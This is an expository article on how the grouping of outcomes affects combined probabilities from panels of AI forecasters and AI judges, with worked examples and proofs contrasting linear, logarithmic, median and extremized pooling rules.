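# How the grouping of outcomes changes judgments combined from several AI evaluators

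## How judgments are combined, and where the list of outcomes enters

Developers and researchers often ask several AI models the same question and combine the answers. The question may ask for the probability of a future event, a rating of a piece of writing, or a yes-or-no verdict on a claim. Each model or person that answers is an evaluator, the evaluators form a panel, and a formula or a vote combines their answers into one. The combined answer sometimes depends on how finely the question divides the possible outcomes, even though this has nothing to do with the case being judged. For example, a panel choosing among "acceptable", "minor fault" and "serious fault" can give a different probability of "acceptable" than the same panel choosing between "acceptable" and "faulty".

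### Who combines AI judgments, and why

People do this in forecasting, for example. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs tournaments for AI forecasting programs ("bots") and compares the combined forecasts of a team of the ten best bots with those of a team of ten professional human forecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that the bot team finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap well within chance. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind, so it matters which forecasters are combined. In the spring tournament, the best single bot had trailed by 4.51 points and teams of two to ten bots by roughly 2, although differences that small are noisy.

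Simple arithmetic explains much of the gain. Write $y$ for the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), $p_i$ for the probability from evaluator $i$, and $\bar p$ for the average of $n$ such probabilities. Then

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-y)^2-\frac1n\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2.$$

The squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their answers. For example, if two evaluators forecast 0.6 and 0.8 for an event that happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10, while the averaged forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09. Averaging therefore helps more when evaluators err in different directions. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, use this identity to explain their results on 113 yes-or-no forecasting questions. Their best team of five forecasts drew on four models.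 Removing Grok 4 hurt that team the most, even though it ranked only third on its own.

Averaging repeated runs of a single system can also help. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) averaged ten independent forecasts per question and got a mean squared error of 0.1140, compared with 0.1182 for one forecast picked at random.

The other common setting is grading. An AI judge is a language model that rates another system's output, and using a panel of judges guards against the quirks of any one of them. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI systems answer questions about office documents. It breaks each reference answer into small claims, and three judges (GPT-5.4 Thinking, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) independently decide whether the system's answer states each claim. The majority verdict counts. Gemini was stricter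 than the other two judges, and pairs of judges reached the full panel's verdict on only 78 to 89 percent of claims. Because judges differ in severity, *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, scores each essay by the median of three judges' marks, which limits the influence of one unusually harsh or lenient judge.

### Lists of outcomes

A partition is a list of outcomes of which exactly one must be true. For example, in the spring tournament Metaculus asked where March 2026 would rank among the warmest Marches on record, and offered four options: warmest, second or third, fourth to tenth, and outside the top ten. Metaculus could have grouped the same possible ranks differently. Merging the first two options would give "top three", and splitting the second would give "second" and "third" separately. Either change is a regrouping.

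The probability of a merged outcome is the sum of the probabilities of the outcomes merged into it. A forecaster who gives 0.2 to "warmest" and 0.3 to "second or third" is therefore committed to 0.5 for "top three". A set of stated probabilities is coherent if at least one probability distribution agrees with all of it. A forecaster who gives 0.2, 0.3 and then 0.6 for "top three" is incoherent, because no distribution agrees with all three numbers. Much of the theory of combining opinions sets this problem aside. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew mostly assume that individual opinions are coherent, and they describe the assumption as an idealization.

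A judgment of an event shows framing dependence when it changes only because the outcomes were regrouped. An example would be "warmest" becoming more or less probable because someone merged or split the other options. Giving "top three" a higher probability than "warmest" is not framing dependence, because those are different events.

### Two ways to pool

An opinion pool is a rule that turns several probability distributions into one. The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean. For evaluators with weights $w_i$ that sum to one, the pooled probability of an outcome $x$ is

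$$P_{\text{lin}}(x)=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x).$$

In Elkin and Pettigrew's example, three epidemiologists are 20, 60 and 70 percent sure that polio will be gone by 2030. A linear pool with equal weights gives 50 percent. If the third works on something other than polio and gets a weight of one fifth, against two fifths for each colleague, the pool gives 46 percent. Given the weights, either figure depends only on the three opinions about that one event, however the experts divide up the alternatives. Aitchison and colleagues also use a linear pool, and then keep the result between 0.05 and 0.95.

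The logarithmic pool takes the weighted geometric mean instead. Geometric means of probabilities usually add up to less than one, so the formula needs a second step that rescales them. Pennock and Wellman (1999), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, write both steps as one fraction:

$$P_{\log}(x)=\frac{\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}}{\sum_{z}\prod_i p_i(z)^{w_i}}.$$

The list affects the result through the denominator, which sums over every outcome $z$ on the list. The pooled probability of $x$ therefore depends on how the evaluators spread their probability over the other outcomes.

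With only two outcomes the rescaling cancels out of the odds. What remains is an average of log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability $p$ are $\log(p/(1-p))$:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\sum_i w_i\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

Forecasting systems often use this form and sometimes multiply the average by a constant above one to push cautious forecasts towards 0 or 1. Alur and colleagues tested a version with a constant of √3.

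One attraction of the more complicated pool is external Bayesianity, which means that updating every evaluator on new evidence and then pooling gives the same result as pooling first and then updating the pool. The linear pool generally lacks this property, but it has the marginalization property, which means that merging outcomes before pooling gives the same result as merging them afterwards. Pennock and Wellman treat both properties as requirements for consistency before and after pooling, and theorems show that no reasonable pool can meet both in general.

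A logarithmic pool also favors scores on which the judges agree, because it multiplies their probabilities. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) chose it for this reason in *JudgeMoE*, which combines six small AI judges that each give a probability for every score on the scale. They note that one judge with a near-zero probability for the right score can drag down that score's combined probability.

### A worked example

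Two equally weighted evaluators, A and B, rate the same output. Each thinks it is as likely to be acceptable as faulty. If it is faulty, A expects the fault to be minor and B expects it to be serious.

| Outcome | A | B | Linear pool | Geometric mean | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| Minor fault | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1875 |
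| Serious fault | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.1875 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The linear pool averages the evaluators' probabilities for each outcome. The result is (0.50 + 0.50)/2 = 0.50 for "acceptable" and (0.45 + 0.05)/2 = 0.25 for each fault.

The logarithmic pool starts with the geometric mean of the probabilities given to each outcome. "Acceptable" gets √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.50, and each fault gets √(0.45 × 0.05) = 0.15. These add up to 0.50 + 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.80, so each is divided by 0.80 so that they sum to 1. "Acceptable" becomes 0.50/0.80 = 0.625, and each fault becomes 0.15/0.80 = 0.1875.

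If the two faults are merged into one outcome, "faulty", A gives it 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50 and B gives it 0.05 + 0.45 = 0.50. The linear pool again gives "acceptable" 0.50. The geometric mean is √(0.50 × 0.50) = 0.50 for both outcomes. These means already sum to one, so the logarithmic pool also gives "acceptable" 0.50.

Merging the two faults lowers the logarithmic pool's probability that the output is acceptable from 0.625 to 0.50, although neither evaluator has changed their mind. A developer who releases only outputs above 0.60 would release this one under the longer list and hold it back under the shorter one. The extra 0.125 comes from A and B's disagreement about which fault is more likely, which has no bearing on whether the output is acceptable. The geometric mean of two different probabilities is lower than their arithmetic mean, so under the longer list each fault gets 0.15 instead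 of 0.25. Rescaling the total to 1 then adds most of the missing 0.20 to the outcome on which A and B agree. Once the faults are merged, A and B agree on both outcomes, so pooling leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Refinements of the rule can make the effect larger. Liu and colleagues sharpen their pool by raising the geometric means to the power 1/0.7 before rescaling. With equal weights, this would give "acceptable" a probability of about 0.74 with three outcomes and leave it at 0.50 with two.

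Like the logarithmic pool, other rules can give different results when outcomes are merged. For multiple-choice questions, Metaculus takes the median probability of each option and rescales the medians to sum to one. Suppose we add a third evaluator to the example, with probabilities 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The medians are then 0.50, 0.05 and 0.05, and rescaling raises the probability of "acceptable" to 0.83. If the two faults are merged, the medians are 0.50 and 0.50, so "acceptable" stays at 0.50. Merging can also change the result of a vote. If three of seven judges choose "acceptable", two choose "minor fault" and two choose "serious fault", "acceptable" has the most votes, but it loses four to three if the faults count as one option.

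### Two causes of framing dependence

A and B are coherent throughout the example. Each holds one distribution and gets its figure for a merged outcome by adding the figures for the parts. The combined judgment changes with the grouping only because of the combining rule, and it would change in the same way if the evaluators were ideally rational.

The second possible cause is the evaluators themselves. Suppose someone asks A and B again, offering only "acceptable" and "faulty", and both now give "acceptable" 0.60 instead of 0.50. Their answers have changed with the options. Each answer is coherent by itself, since 0.60 and 0.40 sum to one, as the three earlier numbers did. The incoherence appears only when one compares the answers across the two lists. This matters particularly for AI judges, because software often forces their probabilities to sum to one. Liu and colleagues, for instance,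 rescale the probabilities that a model assigns to the allowed scores. Rescaling guarantees a valid distribution for any one list, but not consistency between lists. The linear pool does not correct the problem, because it only averages the evaluators' answers, giving 0.50 with the longer list and 0.60 with the shorter one.

Both causes can operate together and offset each other. In this last case, the logarithmic pool gives 0.625 from the three-option answers. Adding up each evaluator's original fault probabilities and pooling again gives 0.50, so the rule lowers the figure by 0.125. Pooling the two-option answers gives 0.60, so the change in the evaluators' answers raises it by 0.10. Comparing only 0.625 with 0.60 would make grouping seem to have little effect. Separating the two causes requires both the recorded answers, merged by addition, and fresh answers to the shorter list.

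Proofs, philosophical arguments and reanalyses of recorded scores hold the evaluators' answers fixed, so they concern the combining rule. Experiments with people and with language models change the options and collect new answers, so they concern the evaluators. Tests of remedies can concern either the rule or the evaluators.

Ordinary sensitivity to wording differs from both. If "minor fault" becomes "small problem" and the probabilities change, the evaluator has reacted to the words, since the list still divides the possibilities in the same way. Such reactions are common in AI judges, and Liu and colleagues name prompt design and grading scales among the things that change evaluation results. An experimenter cannot change how the list groups outcomes without also changing the text of the question. A shift after regrouping therefore means little without knowing how much the same evaluator's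 probabilities change when only the wording changes, or when the identical question is repeated. Changes of rating scale, say from 1–5 to 1–10, are harder still to interpret, because they alter both the number of options and the meaning of the labels.

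## Proofs: which ways of averaging probabilities survive regrouping

In the worked example, merging two kinds of fault moved the logarithmic pool's probability of "acceptable" from 0.625 to 0.50, while the linear pool stayed at 0.50. Other numbers would have shown the same contrast. Around 1980 statisticians proved that, under mild assumptions, weighted arithmetic means are the only pools whose results never change with regrouping. The proofs assume that the evaluators' answers are coherent.

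### Why regrouping leads to weighted means

McConway's theorem (1981) covers pooling rules that apply to every way of grouping a set of at least three outcomes. Such a rule must be a linear pool, with the same weights for every event, if it meets two conditions. It must have the marginalization property, meaning that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result, and it must give an event zero probability whenever every evaluator does. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, credit the result jointly to McConway and to Aczél and Wagner (1980). Their version replaces the second condition with unanimity preservation, which requires the pool to return the evaluators' distribution when they all hold the same one.

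The proof has two steps. In the first, we take any event $E$ and merge everything else into "not $E$". The only inputs on this two-outcome list are the evaluators' probabilities for $E$, because each evaluator's probability for "not $E$" is one minus its probability for $E$. The marginalization property requires the pooled probability of $E$ to be the same on the longer list, so that pooled probability depends only on the probability each evaluator gives $E$, however they spread the rest. Dietrich and List call this condition "independence", and McConway showed that it is equivalent to the marginalization property.

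The second step uses the fact that probabilities add. Call the outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$. Let the vector $x$ hold the evaluators' probabilities for $a$ and the vector $y$ their probabilities for $b$, and let $c$ take up whatever remains. By the first step there is a function $D_E$ for each event $E$ that turns the evaluators' probabilities into the pooled one. Since the pooled probabilities must add up,

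$$D_{a\text{ or }b}(x+y)=D_a(x)+D_b(y).$$

If every evaluator gives $b$ zero, then $D_b(0)=0$ and the equation reduces to $D_{a\text{ or }b}(x)=D_a(x)$. Giving $a$ zero instead shows that $D_{a\text{ or }b}$ equals $D_b$ as well. All the functions are therefore one function $D$, and

$$D(x+y)=D(x)+D(y).$$

This is Cauchy's functional equation. With two evaluators it implies $D(x_1,x_2)=D(x_1,0)+D(0,x_2)$, so each evaluator makes a separate contribution. Doubling or tripling an evaluator's probability doubles or triples its contribution. Contributions also cannot be negative, which rules out nonlinear solutions. The remaining solutions have the form $D(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, where the weights sum to one because an event that is certain to happen must get probability one.

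The argument needs a third outcome to hold the probability left over from $x$ and $y$. With only two outcomes, $x$ and $y$ must sum to one for every evaluator, and the only requirement is that the two pooled probabilities also sum to one. Averaging log-odds meets this requirement, so a system that forecasts a single yes-or-no question can average log-odds without inconsistency. A conflict can arise only when the same event also appears on a longer list of outcomes.

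The theorem also rules out giving each evaluator more weight on the events they know best. Dietrich and List point out that such weights can produce probabilities that do not sum to 1. In the worked example, A and B give probabilities of (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) and (0.50, 0.05, 0.45). Suppose A gets a weight of 0.9 on minor faults, B gets 0.9 on serious faults, and they count equally on "acceptable". The weighted means are then 0.50, 0.41 and 0.41, which sum to 1.32. Rescaling them would lower "acceptable" to 0.38, and the result would again depend on the list of outcomes.

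*Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) reports a 2025 result by Dietrich and List that also singles out the linear pool, but starts from a requirement against manipulation, applied to one proposition at a time.

### Adding a fixed distribution

Without the assumption about zeros, a slightly larger family of rules qualifies. Genest (1984), in *Pooling operators with the marginalization property*, proved that every rule with the marginalization property has the form

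$$T=\sum_i W_iP_i+\Bigl(1-\sum_i W_i\Bigr)Q,$$

where $P_i$ is evaluator $i$'s distribution and $Q$ is a distribution that someone fixes in advance. The weights $W_i$ lie between −1 and 1, and no subset of them may have a sum outside that range.

For example, suppose $Q$ is a record of past frequencies (0.70, 0.20 and 0.10) with a weight of 0.2, and A and B have weights of 0.4 each. "Acceptable" then gets 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.54. If the two faults are merged, the past frequencies become 0.70 and 0.30, and "acceptable" still gets 0.54. This rule violates the assumption about zeros, since a serious fault would get a probability of 0.02 even if both evaluators ruled it out. It also violates unanimity preservation, because $Q$ pulls the pool away from a distribution that everyone shares.

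$Q$ has to be a single distribution whose probabilities add when outcomes are merged. Mixing in a little of the uniform distribution over the listed options, a common way to avoid extreme forecasts, does not meet this condition. With three options, "acceptable" gets 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.47. With two it gets 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.50. The evaluators' average is 0.50 in both cases, but the uniform probability of "acceptable" rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

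Genest's formula also admits some absurd rules. If every $W_i$ is zero, the rule ignores the evaluators and always returns $Q$. Weights can also be negative. With one evaluator, a weight of −1/2 and a uniform $Q$ over three outcomes, each outcome gets half of one minus the evaluator's probability. An answer of (0.80, 0.10, 0.10) becomes (0.10, 0.45, 0.45), and "faulty" gets 0.90 whether the last two outcomes are merged before or after applying the rule. The marginalization property therefore guarantees consistency between lists but not accuracy. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) proves that negative weights cannot occur when the outcome is a continuous quantity. Any fixed distribution then gives some interval a tiny probability, and an evaluator with a negative weight could push the pooled probability below zero by putting almost all its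 probability on that interval.

### Questions that do not form one list

These theorems assume that if two events have probabilities, so does the event that one or the other happens. The questions real panels answer often don't meet this assumption. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized*, give the example of a panel that needs probabilities for a blizzard and for a rise in interest rates, but not for "a blizzard or a rise in interest rates". They require only that the set of events contain the negation of each event in it. They keep the condition that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event, and ask when this condition still forces a linear pool. The answer depends on how the events are logically connected and on which kinds of agreement the pool must preserve.

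Comparisons between pairs of outputs are a case where pooling must be linear, given one condition on agreement. If a panel ranks three outputs $x$, $y$ and $z$ without ties, the events "$x$ beats $y$", "$y$ beats $z$" and "$z$ beats $x$" cannot all be true, although any two of them can. Dietrich and List show that, under the condition, an inconsistent set of three or more events with this structure is enough to make linear pooling necessary. The condition is roughly that if every evaluator's answers are compatible with certainty about one event given another, the pooled answers must be too.

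Averaging log-odds separately for each comparison can produce probabilities that no distribution over rankings matches, even when every evaluator is coherent. In any ranking at most two of the three comparisons are true, so their probabilities cannot sum to more than 2. Suppose one evaluator gives them probabilities of 0.98, 0.98 and 0.04, and another gives 0.98, 0.04 and 0.98. Both sets are coherent and sum to exactly 2. Averaging the log-odds gives 0.98, 0.59 and 0.59, which sum to about 2.16 and so exceed the limit. The arithmetic means are 0.98, 0.51 and 0.51, which sum to 2.

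For logically unrelated questions, more depends on the agreement condition. Suppose a panel forecasts a blizzard, a rise in interest rates and a change of government. Averaging log-odds question by question always gives coherent answers here, because any three probabilities for unrelated events are coherent. But if two evaluators answer (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), either could be certain that at least one of the events will happen, because each set sums to 1. The averaged log-odds correspond to about 0.41, 0.41 and 0.01, which sum to 0.84, so the pooled answers exclude that certainty. Dietrich and List prove that if a pool must never exclude a certainty that every evaluator might privately hold, it must be linear even for three unrelated questions. This is a strong condition, and someone who rejects it can keep the log-odds average.

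Questions about thresholds leave the most freedom in choosing an averaging rule. "Warmest March on record", "top three" and "top ten" are nested, because each event implies the next. Dietrich and List show that nonlinear rules always exist for such a set, even under their strongest agreement condition. The categories of a rating scale are also ordered, so one can pool the probability of being at or below each cut-off, rather than the probability of each category, and then take differences. At the cut-off "acceptable", A and B both give 0.50. At "no worse than a minor fault", A gives 0.95 and B gives 0.55. Averaging log-odds at each cut-off gives 0.50 and 0.83, so "acceptable" gets 0.50, a minor fault 0.33 and a serious fault 0.17. Merging the two faults removes the second cut-off but doesn't affect the first, so "acceptable" stays at 0.50.

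This is consistent with McConway's theorem, because the method gives matching results before and after a merge only when the merged outcomes are neighbors. Merging "acceptable" with "serious fault" would change the result. The method also gives the two faults different probabilities, although B's probabilities for them are A's swapped and the linear pool gives each fault 0.25.

The same paper connects these results to yes-or-no verdicts. The conditions that require a linear pool for probabilities cannot generally produce one for verdicts, because a weighted mean of ones and zeros usually falls between the two. For verdicts, the same conditions instead require a rule that follows a single evaluator, which excludes every voting rule that treats evaluators equally.

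### The direction of the logarithmic pool's shift

The logarithmic pool lacks the marginalization property, but its error has a predictable direction. Let evaluator $i$ give $a_i$ to "acceptable", $b_i$ to a minor fault and $c_i$ to a serious fault, and write

$$G_a=\prod_i a_i^{w_i},\qquad G_b=\prod_i b_i^{w_i},\qquad G_c=\prod_i c_i^{w_i},\qquad G_{bc}=\prod_i (b_i+c_i)^{w_i}.$$

The pooled probability of "acceptable" is $G_a/(G_a+G_b+G_c)$ with three outcomes and $G_a/(G_a+G_{bc})$ with two. The numerator is the same, so the comparison comes down to $G_{bc}$ against $G_b+G_c$. Hölder's inequality settles it:

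$$\prod_i (b_i+c_i)^{w_i}\;\ge\;\prod_i b_i^{w_i}+\prod_i c_i^{w_i}.$$

Splitting the rivals of "acceptable" can therefore only raise its pooled probability or leave it unchanged.

A short proof also shows how large the shift is. Let $s_i=b_i/(b_i+c_i)$ be the share of evaluator $i$'s fault probability that goes to the minor fault. Dividing the right side of the inequality by the left gives

$$\rho=\prod_i s_i^{w_i}+\prod_i(1-s_i)^{w_i}\;\le\;\sum_i w_is_i+\sum_i w_i(1-s_i)=1,$$

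because a geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean with the same weights. The two means are equal only when all the numbers are equal. So $\rho$ is 1, and regrouping has no effect, exactly when every evaluator with a positive weight splits the rivals in the same ratio.

Since $G_b+G_c=\rho\,G_{bc}$, splitting the rivals divides the odds against "acceptable" by $1/\rho$, or in other words

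$$\text{odds of "acceptable" with three outcomes}=\frac{\text{odds with two outcomes}}{\rho}.$$

The factor depends only on how each evaluator divides its total fault probability among the faults, not on the size of that total. In the worked example, A puts nine tenths of its fault probability on a minor fault and B puts one tenth there, so $\rho=0.3+0.3=0.6$. Odds of 1 become 1.67, which corresponds to the probability of 0.625 found earlier.

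The shift can reverse a decision on which all the evaluators agree. Suppose two equally weighted evaluators assign probabilities of (0.40, 0.58, 0.02) and (0.40, 0.02, 0.58) to "acceptable" and two separate faults. Both think the output is more likely faulty than acceptable. The geometric mean for each fault is √(0.58 × 0.02), or about 0.108, and the total is 0.40 + 0.108 + 0.108 = 0.615. After rescaling, "acceptable" gets 0.40/0.615 = 0.65. With the faults merged, both evaluators give (0.40, 0.60), and the pooled probability of "acceptable" is 0.40. A developer who releases any output that is more likely acceptable than faulty would release this one under the longer list, against the judgment of both evaluators.

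This effect can push the pooled probability arbitrarily close to 1. For example, both evaluators might give "acceptable" only 0.10, while one gives a minor fault 0.8999 and a serious one 0.0001, and the other does the reverse. The three-outcome pool then gives "acceptable" 0.84. The logarithmic pool preserves unanimity about a whole distribution, but not about a single event when the evaluators disagree about the rest.

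Splitting "acceptable" instead lowers its pooled probability. Suppose A and B still give it 0.50 each, but the list now divides it into "good" and "adequate" and leaves "faulty" whole. If A gives 0.45 and 0.05 to the two grades and B gives 0.05 and 0.45, their total after pooling is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. When a list splits both sides, the odds of "acceptable" are multiplied by its factor $\rho$ and divided by the factor for "faulty", so pooling shifts probability away from the side whose subdivisions the judges disagree about more. A grading scheme with one passing category and many kinds of failure will therefore tend to favor passing, provided that the judges disagree about the kind of failure.

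The logarithmic pool does not satisfy marginalization consistency, as the examples above show. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) write in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* that it does, but the theorem they cite is about external Bayesianity.

### What the logarithmic pool preserves

External Bayesianity concerns evidence that all evaluators receive. Let $L(x)$ be the probability of that evidence if outcome $x$ is true. By Bayes' rule, an evaluator who held $p_i$ before now holds

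$$p_i^L(x)=\frac{L(x)\,p_i(x)}{\sum_z L(z)\,p_i(z)}.$$

A pool is externally Bayesian if one can apply this formula before or after pooling with the same result. For the logarithmic pool the proof takes one line. Apart from rescaling,

$$\prod_i\bigl(L(x)\,p_i(x)\bigr)^{w_i}=L(x)^{\sum_i w_i}\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}=L(x)\prod_i p_i(x)^{w_i}.$$

The last step requires the weights to sum to one. If they sum to more, the evidence counts more than once. This happens in forecasting systems that multiply the average log-odds by a constant such as √3. Shared evidence then enters as $L^{\sqrt3}$ if the evaluators update before their probabilities are pooled, and as $L$ if the pooled probability is updated instead.

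The simplest kind of evidence rules an outcome out. Suppose A and B learn that the fault, if there is one, cannot be serious. A's remaining probabilities, 0.50 and 0.45, rescale to 0.526 and 0.474. B's, 0.50 and 0.05, rescale to 0.909 and 0.091. The logarithmic pool of these gives "acceptable" 0.77. Dropping the serious fault from the original pool of 0.625, 0.1875 and 0.1875 and rescaling also gives 0.77. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) calls this property the stability of probability ratios when hypotheses are eliminated. The logarithmic pool therefore gives the same result whether outcomes are deleted before or after pooling, but this does not hold for merging outcomes.

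The linear pool has the opposite pattern. Averaging the updated opinions gives "acceptable" a probability of (0.526 + 0.909)/2 = 0.72, while updating the original average of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 gives 0.50/0.75 = 0.67. The two figures differ because applying Bayes' rule to the average also reweights the evaluators in proportion to the probability each gave to the fault not being serious. A gave this 0.95 and B only 0.55, so the equal weights become 0.95/1.50 = 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B. If A and B update separately, the weights stay at one half.

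This also explains why no ordinary rule has both properties. The marginalization property, together with the assumption about zeros, forces a linear pool. External Bayesianity then requires the pool's weights to stay the same for all evidence and opinions. If two evaluators both have positive weight, there are always some opinions and evidence for which the weights move and the result changes. Both properties therefore hold only when one evaluator has all the weight. Koliander and colleagues prove the same for continuous quantities without the assumption about zeros, so allowing Genest's fixed distribution $Q$ does not yield another rule with both properties. They note that following one evaluator satisfies ten of the twelve conditions they examine, so satisfying many conditions is a poor guide to whether a rule is useful.

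People who build pools face this choice in practice. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes the same conflict for experts who estimate flows of materials through an economy. *LLM-Prior* (2025), a framework for obtaining prior distributions from language models and combining them, favors the logarithmic pool, partly because it is externally Bayesian and preserves log-concavity, a property of many single-peaked distributions. A linear pool of two such distributions can have two peaks.

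*LLM-Prior*, however, wrongly presents the logarithmic pool as the only externally Bayesian rule. *Characterization of Externally Bayesian Pooling Operators*, by Genest, McConway and Schervish, describes the whole class, which includes other rules. Dietrich and List explain in their handbook chapter that the weights may differ between two sets of opinions unless shared evidence could turn one set into the other. Pennock and Wellman also overstate the result when they write that external Bayesianity and unanimity together force a logarithmic pool. Uniqueness requires a further condition, such as that the pooled probability of each outcome, before rescaling, is a fixed function of the evaluators' probabilities for that outcome alone.

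### How a linear pool can lose the property

McConway's theorem guarantees that regrouping won't change a linear pool's combined probabilities only if the weights stay fixed and the average isn't adjusted afterwards. In practice, developers often fit the weights to past performance, which depends on the list of outcomes, so regrouping can change the weights.

Suppose evaluators C and D both judged an earlier output that turned out to have a minor fault. C answered (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) and D answered (0.40, 0.60, 0). C gave a higher probability that the output had some fault (0.80 against 0.60), but D gave a higher probability that the fault was minor (0.60 against 0.40). The Brier score measures error by summing the squared differences between the probabilities and the truth, which was (0, 1, 0). C's error is 0.04 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.56, and D's is 0.16 + 0.16 + 0 = 0.32. Merging the two kinds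 of fault into one outcome reduces C's error to 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, while D's stays at 0.32.

Weighting the evaluators in inverse proportion to these errors gives C 0.36 and D 0.64 under the longer list, and C 0.80 and D 0.20 under the shorter one. Suppose that, for a new output, C assigns "acceptable" a probability of 0.80 and D assigns it 0.40. The linear pool is then 0.55 under the longer list and 0.72 under the shorter one, even though neither evaluator has changed its answer and both calculations use an ordinary weighted mean. A developer can avoid the shift by fitting the weights under one partition and keeping them for all the others.

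Luo and colleagues' method allows the same kind of shift. Each language model submits a prediction and a wager, and the wagers become the weights. If $A_i$ is model $i$'s expected scoring margin over a baseline made from the other models, its expected payout from a wager $w$ is $wA_i-c\,w^2$, where $c$ is a constant that discourages large wagers. The best wager is $A_i/(2c)$, or zero if $A_i$ is negative. The experiments use the Brier score, so regrouping can change the expected margins and therefore the weights. Luo and colleagues found that linear and logarithmic pooling performed similarly in their tests and concluded that the learned wagers mattered more than the choice of pool. If so, keeping the wagers stable across partitions could matter more than the pool's formal properties, though they did not test regrouping.

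Refitting the weights is sometimes justified, because a longer list of outcomes can reveal something about the evaluators. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), a man wants to know whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California. He asks two professors he does not know for the probabilities of four outcomes, which combine the state with whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. The paper concludes from their answers that one professor should get all the weight. Probabilities for the two states alone would not have exposed the problem with the other professor. Whether a pool should ignore such information is a question for the philosophical arguments.

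The other common way to lose the property is extremizing, which pushes an average away from even odds. One version raises each averaged probability to a power above one and rescales. Suppose the average is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and the power is 2. All three squares are 1/9, so rescaling returns the same distribution. If two of the outcomes are merged first, the average is (1/3, 2/3), and the squares are 1/9 and 4/9, which rescale to 1/5 and 4/5. Merging has lowered the probability of the unmerged outcome from 1/3 to 1/5.

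Unlike the shift in the logarithmic pool, this one occurs even if every evaluator gives identical answers, or if there is only one evaluator. If two positive numbers are each raised to the same power above one, the results add up to less than their sum raised to that power. Splitting an outcome's rivals therefore always raises its extremized probability. The grouping can also determine whether extremizing raises or lowers that probability. Squaring and rescaling an average of (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) raises the first outcome to 0.47, because it is the most probable of the three. If the other two are merged, the average is (0.40, 0.60), and squaring and rescaling lowers the first outcome to 0.31.

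Extremizing each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question does not solve the problem. If three exclusive outcomes each have an average probability of 1/3 and a system multiplies their log-odds by √3, each probability falls to 0.23 and their total falls from 1 to 0.69. Limits on the pooled probability cause a similar problem near 0 and 1. A floor of 0.05, like the one Aitchison and colleagues use, would raise two outcomes at 0.02 each to a total of 0.10, but if they were merged into one outcome at 0.04, it would raise that outcome only to 0.05.

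There is still good reason to extremize in some cases. Dietrich and List describe a panel of climate experts who all start from a much lower probability for an event and reach 0.9 after each sees different private evidence. Together they have more evidence than any one of them, so the pooled probability should exceed 0.9. For evaluators with separate evidence and a uniform starting point, Dietrich and List multiply the probabilities and rescale. When two such evaluators agree, this amounts to squaring each probability and rescaling.

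The uniform starting point explains the example with thirds. On a list of three, an answer of 1/3 matches the starting point, so it reflects no evidence either way, and squaring leaves it unchanged after rescaling. On a list of two, the starting point is 1/2, so the same answer counts as evidence against the outcome, and squaring counts that supposed evidence twice. One remedy is to fix the starting distribution once, merge it along with the outcomes, and divide the product of the two evaluators' probabilities by it. With a starting point of (1/3, 2/3), two answers of (1/3, 2/3) then combine to (1/3, 2/3).

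The remedy is only partial. Suppose both evaluators answer (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), again from a uniform starting point over three outcomes. The rule gives the first outcome 0.38 on the full list and 0.47 after the other two are merged. On the full list, the rule compounds both evaluators' evidence for the second outcome, which lowers the probability of the first. Merging the second outcome with the third averages away much of that evidence before the rule combines it.

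## Arguments: should a combined probability have to survive regrouping?

The theorems identify the rules whose results don't depend on how outcomes are grouped. Whether anyone should insist on such a rule is a separate question that depends partly on who writes the list of outcomes. A developer who grades a model's outputs with a panel of AI judges may write the question, choose the answer options and set the threshold for release. An argument about pooling should still be sound when one party controls all three.

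### Steering the result through the options

Suppose a developer releases an output only if the panel's combined probability for "acceptable" is at least 0.60, and two equally weighted judges each give it 0.50. With the options "acceptable" and "faulty", the logarithmic pool also gives 0.50. The developer can then try splitting "faulty" into narrower options. This never lowers the pooled probability of "acceptable", and it can raise it past 0.60 even if the judges disagree only mildly about which faults are likely. For example, suppose a fault has five unrelated yes-or-no features, such as whether a user would notice it. On each feature, one judge divides its fault probability 70 to 30 and the other 30 to 70. Listing all 32 kinds of fault as separate options raises "acceptable" to 0.61.

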